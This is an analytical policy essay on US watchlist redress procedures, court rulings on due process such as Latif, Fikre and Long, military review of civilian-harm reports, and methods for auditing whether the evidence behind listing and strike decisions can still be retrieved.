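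The program first compares the traveler's details with the watchlist. If they match or nearly match, it forwards the complaint to the screening center's redress office, which checks whether the traveler is the listed person and, if so, whether the entry should stay. About 98 percent of inquiries have no connection to a watchlisted identity.

The redress office does not receive a record of how the screener made the match. It can redo the comparison, but it can't tell whether the screener relied on a misspelled name, a wrong birth date or a poor face match. So it may clear the traveler without finding the fault, and the same fault may stop someone else. The screening agency should save the fields it compared, any match score and the name of the person who accepted the match, and send them with the complaint.

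The second stage is open only to US persons on the No Fly List whom an airline has turned away. The program tells them their status, and they can ask for the criterion they met and an unclassified summary of the reasons. They can then submit evidence. Moharam asked in March 2018 and waited 23 months for an answer. In the summary, the government said it had concerns about his activities in Yemen between 2011 and 2017 that his interview at a US consulate had not eased. It didn't identify the activities. Moharam asked for a copy of the interview and for his lawyers, who had top-secret clearance, to be given the secret evidence. The government refused both requests.

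In the third stage, the screening center recommends keeping the person on the list. The head of TSA reviews the whole file and can keep the person on the list, remove them, or send the case back for more information. In June 2022 TSA kept Moharam on the list. In May 2024, six and a half years after the refused flight, the screening center took him off it. The letter cited only "an assessment of the currently available information".

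In fiscal 2022 and 2023, US persons on the watchlist made 268 inquiries. Of these, 88 led to removal, nine to a downgrade (for example, from the No Fly List to the Expanded Selectee List), and 171 to no change. Another 21 applicants had been mistaken for someone on the list. GAO and the Oversight Board both report 268, but both relied on government data, so this is probably one count reported twice.

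Almost all the successful applicants won in the first stage, before they were told why they were listed. GAO found that nine people asked for reasons during roughly the same period. By the end of September 2023, one had been downgraded and eight were still waiting. According to the Oversight Board, no third-stage review had led to a removal or downgrade as of April 2024. The third stage may still be useful, because by then the screening center has already reviewed each case twice and removed people it considered wrongly listed. But there are too few cases to show that it catches errors.

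A lawsuit can speed up redress. When the redress office learns that an applicant with a watchlist-related inquiry has sued, it gives the relevant agencies 10 days to send any updates that might affect the person's status. The redress process as a whole had no time limit as of August 2025, although GAO had recommended one. If agencies can check their files within 10 days for people who sue, they could probably set a similar deadline for everyone else.

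### What a removal shows

About a third of the listed US persons who applied came off the watchlist, but that share doesn't show how many entries were wrong when agencies made them. A person may have since left an armed group, or a work record unavailable at the time of the nomination may have arrived. The screening center may also have reviewed the same facts and found them weaker. Just Security acknowledges that removals may reflect new information but says they may also indicate widespread errors.

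The 268 applicants also don't represent everyone on the list. They were fewer than one in 20 of the roughly 6,000 listed US persons, and people who know they are innocent may be more likely to apply. The 171 unchanged entries weren't necessarily right, since most of those applicants had no chance to answer the evidence.

To make the figures meaningful, the reviewer should answer two questions each time and record both answers:

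| | Meets the standard today | Doesn't meet it today |
|---|---|---|
| **Met it when listed** | Keep the entry | Remove it and record what changed |
| **Didn't meet it when listed** | Keep it on the new evidence and correct the old | Remove it and check the nominator's other entries |

The reviewer can answer the first question only if the record preserves the evidence, with dates, as it stood on the day of listing. A false report could have met the standard at the time if nobody had reason to doubt it, so the record should separately note any source that later proved wrong. The government could publish yearly totals for the four outcomes without naming anyone.

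### *Latif*: giving people reasons they can answer

Before 2015, the redress program did not tell anyone whether they were on the No Fly List. Thirteen people who believed they were on it challenged this in *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), usually called *Latif v. Holder*. Four were veterans, including a former Marine who got stuck in Egypt and lost disability payments of $899 a month because he couldn't attend the required medical evaluations.

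Judge Anna Brown of the federal district court in Oregon applied the test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. Brown gave great weight to both the plaintiffs' freedom to travel and national security. But she found a high risk of error, because reasonable suspicion is a low standard and only the government knew the evidence. A judge reviewing the listing would see the same one-sided file. She cited the Ibrahim case to show that such errors can last for years.

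Brown called the procedure "wholly ineffective" and ruled that it violated the constitutional right to due process. The government had to tell the plaintiffs their status, give reasons specific enough for them to respond with relevant evidence, and add their responses to the record that later reviewers and judges would use. Brown suggested unclassified summaries or disclosure to cleared lawyers but let the government design the new procedure. The government could still withhold reasons in a particular case after considering the information, the threat and other ways to let the person respond, but a court had to be able to review that choice.

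The ruling means the record needs a releasable version of the agency's reasons, the person's reply, and an explanation of anything the agency withholds. Agencies can lose these replies, as when a Treasury Department office misplaced a charity's submission, including 1,369 pages of evidence, in an earlier case that Brown discussed.

Agencies should write the releasable reasons when they nominate someone. Some intelligence reports already include a *tearline*, a less secret version of the text that can go to more readers. If the analyst writes one for each claim, lawyers won't have to work out years later what the agency can safely disclose. A language model could draft these versions, but the analyst would have to check that it hasn't changed "the group tried to recruit him" to "he has links to the group".

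In April 2015 the government announced that it would tell US persons whether they were on the No Fly List and possibly why, according to ACLU's *Kashem et al v. Barr et al*. The ACLU, which represented the plaintiffs, still objected that there was no live hearing and that the government withheld mitigating evidence. In a second *Opinion and Order* (2016), Brown found that the new procedure met most of her requirements "in principle". The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld it in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), but only as the government had applied it to those plaintiffs. The court declined to say whether the same procedure would be adequate in another case.

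### *Fikre*: keeping the reasons after removal

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents told him at the US embassy in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused and later sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that the case was therefore *moot*, meaning no live dispute was left for a court to decide. It promised not to relist him based on "currently available information".

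In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that this promise was not enough to end the case. To end a case by stopping the conduct at issue, a defendant has to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to resume. The promise covered what Fikre had already done, but didn't rule out relisting him for doing the same things in the future, such as attending the same mosque.

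The Court did not decide whether the listing had been lawful or order the government to disclose its reasons. In a separate opinion, Justices Alito and Kavanaugh wrote that they did not understand the decision to require disclosure of classified information, even to a court. But an agency that no longer knows why it listed someone can't easily show that it won't do so again. The agency therefore has to keep its reasons after it removes someone from the list, and an official who promises not to relist a person should record exactly which conduct the promise covers.

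### Rulings since *Fikre*

Moharam received the same promise as Fikre but lost. He had asked the D.C. Circuit to set aside TSA's order and expressly declined to seek a declaration or an injunction. The court held that nothing was left to set aside once he was off the list, and dismissed the case in April 2025. It added that repeated conduct can count as new intelligence, so a ruling on the old file wouldn't prevent a new listing. The court also reasoned that any right he had to know the reasons for his listing existed only to help him contest it.

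In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighboring states, decided *Long v. Bondi* (2025) the other way. Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran, had lost his No Fly claims because the government had removed him from the list. The court revived them under *Fikre*. It also let him challenge his place on the wider watchlist, because TSA had denied him credentials relevant to his work as a truck driver. These rulings let his case continue without deciding whether the listings were justified.

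The reasons Long received show that a summary can be specific on one point and vague on another. One reason was his arrest in Gaziantep, Turkey, in November 2015, which he can check and explain. The other was that he had "participated in training" that might make him a threat. That phrase could mean almost anything, including his years in the Air Force.

In *Khalid v. Blanche* (April 2026), the D.C. Circuit made it harder to challenge a place on the No Fly List and on the wider watchlist at once. Saad Bin Khalid, a US citizen, was on both. Only an appeals court may set aside TSA's No Fly order, but a challenge to the watchlist entry belongs in a district court, because the screening center alone controls that list. The No Fly List is part of the watchlist, so a district judge who removed Khalid from the watchlist would in effect cancel TSA's order. The D.C. Circuit held that a district judge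 may not do that and upheld the dismissal of his watchlist suit, with one of the three judges dissenting.

An appeals court can take someone off the No Fly List, but it can't order the screening center to correct the underlying entry. If the court finds a claim false, TSA should have to send that finding to the screening center and the nominating agency, and both should have to respond. Otherwise the false claim could stay in the file. This limit on the court arises from the No Fly order, so it shouldn't affect someone like Long who is only on the wider watchlist.

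### The case for secrecy

A suspect who learns that he is on the watchlist may change phones, destroy evidence or warn others. If the government answered every inquiry, a terrorist group could have each member inquire and then choose one who isn't listed to carry out an attack. The reasons for listing someone are more sensitive than whether he is listed. If only two people knew about a meeting, a summary that mentions it could identify the informant. A foreign government might also stop sharing intelligence if its reports turned up in American lawsuits.

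These arguments are serious, and Brown accepted that she could not order the government to give the plaintiffs classified information. But the arguments are weaker for someone an airline has already turned away, because he has good reason to suspect that he is listed and confirming it tells him little. The government has confirmed No Fly status to such US persons for more than a decade, which suggests that it can manage the risk. The Oversight Board recommended also telling Americans on the Selectee List if they file a complaint after repeated extra screening. Foreign citizens would still learn nothing, though one board member suggested extending redress to citizens of close allies.

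Secrecy can also harm security. If the border record concerns another man of the same name, the agencies are watching the wrong person and may be neglecting the right one. The listed man could point out the error immediately, but only if the agency tells him enough to recognize it.

In court, the government can also invoke the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) notes that this can keep plaintiffs from seeing information they need. In *Mohamed v. Holder et al.*, a No Fly case in Virginia, the government went further and argued that the court should dismiss the due process claims because of the privilege.

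### Ways to test secret evidence

Suppose the claim about the trip in May rests on the wrong man's border record, and the listed man was at work that month. Whether anyone discovers this depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Who sees the secret record | Would it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Nobody new | Yes, if it mentions a trip in May; probably not if it says "travel" |
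| Lawyer with a clearance | The person's own lawyer | Perhaps; the lawyer can check the passport number but may not ask the client about the trip |
| Special advocate | A cleared lawyer whom the state appoints to represent the person's interests in secret hearings | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Closed review | The judge and the government | Only if the judge notices a mismatch that no opponent points out |

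Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, at first mainly in deportation cases. Before seeing the secret material, the advocate can talk freely with the person whose case it is. Afterward, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, so the person can't help with the details that matter most. The advocate can still point out weaknesses in the secret evidence and argue that the government should disclose more.

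The main British ruling concerned *control orders*, which could confine a suspect to home for much of the day without a criminal conviction. Like the US watchlist, they required only reasonable suspicion. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government didn't have to reveal its sources. But the hearing was unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and its case rested decisively on secret material. The government revoked some orders rather than disclose more.

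This is a better standard than the one Moharam faced, because it ties disclosure to whether the person can answer. Under it, though, the government may have to drop a restriction on someone dangerous to protect an informant. US courts would also find it hard to follow a British precedent, because they treat the watchlist as a matter of national security and the ban on flying as less severe than confinement.

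The best arrangement would give the listed man both a specific summary and a cleared lawyer. The summary would let him say where he was in May, and the lawyer could compare his answer with the secret record. The Oversight Board suggested that the government consider access for cleared lawyers. If an agency rejects both, the judge should at least receive each claim linked to its source, with any AI-written text marked. A model's summary of the border record might leave out the passport number that would reveal the mistake, and in a closed hearing only the judge would have a reason to look for it.

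### After a strike

Families of people killed in strikes usually have no equivalent of DHS TRIP. They can report a death to the military, and commanders may offer a condolence payment, but families have no general right to payment, a hearing or the reasons for the strike.

People who fear they are targets have little recourse either. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist named in the SKYNET slides, sued the US government in 2017. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), a federal judge dismissed his claims because the slides didn't show that anyone had put him on a list of people to kill. She let a second journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue because he described five narrow escapes from airstrikes in Syria. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, and she dismissed his claims in 2019. An appeals court later held that he hadn't plausibly shown that the United States carried out the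 strikes, but he would have needed the government's own records to show this.

#### How the military examines civilian harm

The Defense Department's Instruction 3000.17, issued in 2023, set out a common procedure for assessing reports of civilian harm. A report can come from a military unit, a journalist, an aid group or a relative. Staff search operational records for a US strike that fits the reported time and place. If they find one, they compare the report with video, damage assessments, intelligence and outside evidence, then decide whether it is more likely than not that the operation harmed civilians. A finding of harm doesn't mean that anyone broke the law. To examine that question, a commander may order a fuller investigation with witness interviews, like the inspector general's inquiry into the Kabul strike.

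The search for a matching strike is the weakest step. Villagers report the local place name and local time, while a strike log may use map coordinates and UTC. A bomb that fell in Mosul at 1:30 a.m. on June 3 would appear in that log at 10:30 p.m. on June 2. Staff who search only for June 3 may find no strike and reject a true report. They should also search the days before and after, under every spelling of the place, and reopen the case if better coordinates arrive.

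Military records can also leave out what survivors know best. Drone video may show that a missile hit a house, but not how many people were asleep inside. Relatives can supply names, ages and photographs, and neighbors may know what the building was for. The file should keep this evidence beside the military's, with the same identifiers and dates, and show why investigators accepted or rejected each item. If investigators write only "insufficient evidence", the family can't tell whether they doubted the death, the location or the identity of the attacker.

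#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 instruction grew out of an action plan that the Pentagon adopted in 2022, after the Kabul strike and press investigations of earlier airstrikes. The plan called for specialists at military commands, a shared system for data on civilian harm, and a center to train and advise commanders. In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the center and the policy office responsible for this work. Congress had established the center by law, so the department could cut its staff but had no clear authority to abolish it.

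The reporting rules for counterterrorism strikes became looser in January 2025, so reports may now come much later. An early report can be wrong, but it records what people believed before they knew outsiders would question the strike. A report written months later may mix those beliefs with what they have learned since.

The 2026 Minab strike tested what was left of the system. The investigators' report may be thorough, but the command that carried out the strike still controls who can read it. An office outside the chain of command should receive the full record as soon as there is a credible allegation, and should be able to publish an unclassified summary if the command does not. Even a short summary could confirm for the families in Minab which country fired the missiles, what the planners thought the building was and how old that information was.

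## Testing whether the sources can be retrieved

Judges and investigators usually open a decision record years after the decision, once someone has sued or died. An agency can test its records much earlier by choosing some past decisions and asking someone who wasn't involved in them to find the evidence. Checking that every entry has citations isn't enough, because a complete citation may lead to a deleted file.

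### How to run the test

1. An auditor draws decisions at random from the watchlist itself or from the list of approved targets.
2. A tester who took no part in the decision receives the decision record. The tester has the necessary clearances but may not question the people who made the decision.
3. The tester retrieves every cited source, in the version that the analyst or system used, and notes how long this took.
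4. The tester reads each source and marks whether it supports its claim fully, partly or not at all.
5. The tester reconstructs what the approver saw, including the screen, the sources opened and any warnings.
6. An official who is qualified to make such decisions decides the case again, using only the retrieved evidence.

The ban on questions matters because an analyst with a good memory can make up for a bad record, and in ten years that analyst may have left. The agency also shouldn't learn which decisions the auditor drew until the test starts, or staff could repair those records first.

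Sampling entries from the watchlist rather than from the stored decision records allows the test to include entries that have no record. This requires a complete list. In 2014 the FBI could not produce a complete list of its own nominations because its case-management system did not track whether agents had submitted someone to the watchlist, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI needs two weeks to add person to terrorist watch list*.

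Records reviewed after complaints can't replace a random sample, because people complain when something has gone wrong. In 2007 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported that 45 percent of the watchlist records the screening center reviewed after complaints needed to be changed or removed. The share for the whole list could be much lower.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
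|---|---|---|
| Sources retrieved | Sources obtained in the right version / all cited sources | A background source counts as much as the one the decision depends on |
| Claims supported | Claims that the retrieved sources fully support / all claims | The result depends on how strict the tester is |
| Time taken | The median time per source, and the time for the slowest tenth | Leaving out sources that never arrive makes the agency look faster |
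| Decisions that stand | Decisions that meet the standard on the retrieved evidence alone / all decisions tested | A decision may fail because evidence is missing, although it was right when made |

The second measure resembles citation recall, except that a source nobody can retrieve does not count as support. A second tester should grade some of the same claims to show how much the result depends on who does the grading.

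Testers can retrieve nearly all the sources and still find that many decisions are missing at least one. If they retrieve 97 percent of sources, each decision cites ten, and the missing ones are scattered at random, only about 74 percent of decisions (0.97¹⁰) have all their sources. Whether a gap matters depends on which source is missing, so the last measure is the most important.

When a decision doesn't stand, the agency should get a short deadline to find the missing evidence and then decide again with whatever it has. The test should still count as a failure even if the agency finds the source, since a later reviewer might not have had the same help.

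A program could do part of this testing for every decision by opening each cited file every night and comparing its hash with the stored one. It would catch a deleted or altered file but not a mistaken one, so people still need to read a sample.

### What the inspector general's audits found

No US agency appears to have published results from a test like this. The closest precedents are audits by the Justice Department's inspector general. For *Review of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2005), auditors took records from two source databases and looked for them in the screening center's database. In 2007 they tested records that had already passed the center's quality checks. For *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), they also reviewed case files at three FBI field offices.

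| Year | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 59 records from an FBI database | 8 missing from one of the center's two databases; 5 inaccurate |
| 2005 | 51 records from the international terrorism database | 3 missing from the same database; 12 inconsistent |
| 2007 | 105 records after routine quality checks | 38% still had errors or inconsistencies |
| 2007 | 15 records after a special review of the No Fly List | No errors |
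| 2009 | 216 FBI terrorism investigations | Subjects missing from the watchlist in 32, against FBI policy |
| 2009 | 85 closed FBI cases | 7 subjects still listed against FBI policy; 61 removed late |
| 2009 | 39 headquarters entries not tied to a current terrorism case | In 31, the case was closed or nobody could say why the person was listed |
| 2009 | 11 nominations by FBI attachés abroad | The current attaché didn't know the reason for any of them |

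The last row comes closest to the retrieval test. Earlier attachés had nominated the 11 entries, and their successors couldn't explain the nominations, so the auditors couldn't determine whether the entries should stay on the watchlist. Attachés had sent at least 489 nominations by the same routes. The auditors mostly chose their samples by judgment and did not design them to support estimates for the whole watchlist, so the findings don't show that all 489 lacked a reason.

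Most of the other tests compared one database with another. This catches copying errors, but a date of birth can match in every database and still belong to the wrong man. In 2005 auditors also found five records that came from neither of the two databases that were supposed to supply them. The center's contractors couldn't explain where they had come from.

The two samples from 2007 suggest that the way people review records greatly affects how many errors remain. If records from the special review had been as error-prone as the others, the chance of drawing 15 without an error would have been less than one in a thousand. During routine checks, the auditors saw some analysts inspect all the supporting documents and others rely on summaries alone.

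#### What was fixed, and what later audits found

The screening center responded to the 2005 audit by increasing the staff for nominations and data quality from 12 to 34 and adding a log of quality checks to each record. Even so, auditors found 6,262 duplicate records in 2007, up from 31 in 2005, and at least a fifth of the 2007 duplicates were inconsistent with the records they duplicated. One record described a person as "armed and dangerous with violent tendencies", while its duplicate had no such warning.

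The 2009 audit led to some immediate corrections. At the three field offices, the FBI removed 59 people who had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Police and other officials had encountered ten of them 49 times in total during that period, once at the White House before a scheduled meeting with the president. The FBI also stopped forwarding the military's nominations of detainees. It had forwarded roughly 50,000, many with little or no derogatory information.

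*The FBI Has Built a Better Terrorist Watchlist* (Government Executive, 2014) reports that the FBI had made considerable progress on accuracy and timeliness by 2014. According to Courthouse News, the auditors found no investigation whose subject was missing from the list, compared with 15 percent in 2009. But removing someone still took about 78 days after officials decided the person no longer posed a threat.

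GAO (2025) examined policies, procedures and data at eight agencies and interviewed officials. The seven agencies that received recommendations agreed with all of them, including recommendations to monitor how long quality checks take. The speed of these checks doesn't show whether anyone can find the evidence behind an entry, though faster checks would help.

### How many decisions to test

Suppose testers examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

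p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1 percent

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of decisions tested. The table applies the exact formula to the 79,700 additions that the government accepted in 2022:

| Decisions tested, with no failures | Failure rate could still be | Failures among 79,700 additions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | about 14,400 |
| 300 | 1% | about 790 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 80 |

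If three of the 300 fail, the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 percent, or roughly 160 to 2,300 additions.

A clean overall result is much weaker evidence about any small group within the sample. If AI helped with only 30 of the 300 decisions and all 30 passed, the failure rate for AI-assisted decisions could still be 9.5 percent. An agency that wants to know about those decisions should draw a separate sample of them. Counting sources instead of decisions would not solve this problem, because the sources are not independent tests. Three hundred decisions may cite 3,000 sources, but one broken link between databases can make hundreds of them fail together.

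Testing a sample of 300 decisions would take one person a little over a year at one working day per decision, which is a small amount of work for a list of more than a million people.

#### When a sample is not enough

A random sample can show that failures are rare, but it is unlikely to catch a particular one unless the sample is very large. The campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. If exactly one of 1,000 entries described a school as a military building, a random sample of 300 would miss it 70 percent of the time. Reviewers would have to check 950 entries to have a 95 percent chance of including it, and checking all 1,000 would take little more work.

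Agencies should therefore review every strike and every No Fly listing in full, and a sample of their other decisions. They should review the sources for a strike before approving it if it is planned days ahead. If the strike is urgent, they have to review them afterward, when the review can only help investigators and protect later targets.

The screening center has shown that a full review is possible. In 2006 and early 2007, it reviewed every No Fly record under new guidance on who belonged on the list. It recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee List and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list.

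Such a review has to count each record once. In early 2007 the center said it had reviewed more than 670,000 records on the wider watchlist, but the inspector general's auditors believed this total was too high because it could count the same record several times.

### Planting errors on purpose

Random testing may miss a particular kind of failure, but an auditor can test for it directly by planting an error for which the correct answer is known. The screening center's auditors did something similar in 2005 by searching for 39 publicly known terrorists. They found 37 in both of the center's databases, another under a very different spelling in one database, and the last in only one database. Records for five of the 39 were not marked for export to all the right screening systems. The 2005 test checked whether names were present but did not check whether anyone could find the evidence behind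 them.

Four planted errors cover much of what can go wrong with sources:

| Planted error | If no warning appears | If a warning appears and staff approve anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A retracted report that an AI summary has already used | The system has no link from the report to the summary, or still searches an old index | Staff don't know what a retraction requires, or treat the summary as separate evidence |
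| One report that appears as two differently worded summaries | The summaries have lost their link to the original | Staff count documents instead of origins |
| A building described from an old image, with a recent "last checked" date | The system uses the date of the check instead of the date of observation | Staff see so many age warnings that they dismiss them |
| A citation to a report that the group "tried to recruit" a man, for the claim that he joined it | The citation checker looks for the same topic instead of support for the claim | Staff don't open the source, or don't notice the difference |

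The run log and the approval log show whether a warning never reached the analysts or people ignored it. Training won't fix the first problem, and adding another warning won't fix the second if people already ignore several a day.

All four errors should involve invented people and places and be planted in a closed copy of the system, because a retraction planted in the live system could end up in a real person's file if the names match.

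Twenty tests of each kind are too few. Even if staff and software catch all 20, the true miss rate could be nearly 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit below 5 percent takes about 60 tests, all of them caught. The auditor should also plant a few known flaws in the testers' own files, because careless testers would overlook an agency's failures.

### Who should run the tests

An agency's own quality staff know the systems and already have access, so they can run small tests every month. But they work for the people whose decisions they review. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has this weakness because it would have the Department of Homeland Security run monthly random audits of its own nominations.

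Inspectors general are more independent, though the president can fire them, as happened in January 2025. Each normally covers one department, but the evidence for a single nomination may be spread across three. A joint review can address this. The Justice Department's 2008 audit of nominations, for example, was part of a joint effort across the intelligence community, led by the inspector general for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

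The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be a natural choice to audit the watchlist, but it needs three members to conduct oversight business and had one in April 2026. Nextgov reports that the board's staff continued to publish reports under a policy for periods without a quorum. A board spokesperson called these reports professional, while civil liberties groups said that work overseen by a single member could not be independent. A favorable audit from a one-member board would probably persuade few people who weren't already convinced.

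That leaves GAO as the most credible choice to lead the testing for now, since it works for Congress, not the president. It is still investigating the watchlist. Its 2026 report is the public version of a sensitive August 2025 report, and GAO notes that the FBI judged some of the information too sensitive to publish. GAO could draw the sample, keep the answers to the planted tests and publish the totals. Inspectors general could supply testers who already have access to the files. For strikes, the testers should come from outside the command that carried them out.

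Besides the decision record, the testers need access to the original sources, the run logs, the approval logs and the hashes that an outside office holds. They also need the separate count of AI requests to detect runs that nobody logged.

An agency with a very sensitive informant may reasonably object to showing the file to another dozen people. One of its officers can instead open the file in front of a single tester, who reads it and takes no copy. If the agency refuses even that, the source should count as not retrieved, and the published results should list such refusals separately. Leaving them out of the calculation would let an agency improve its score by withholding its weakest evidence.
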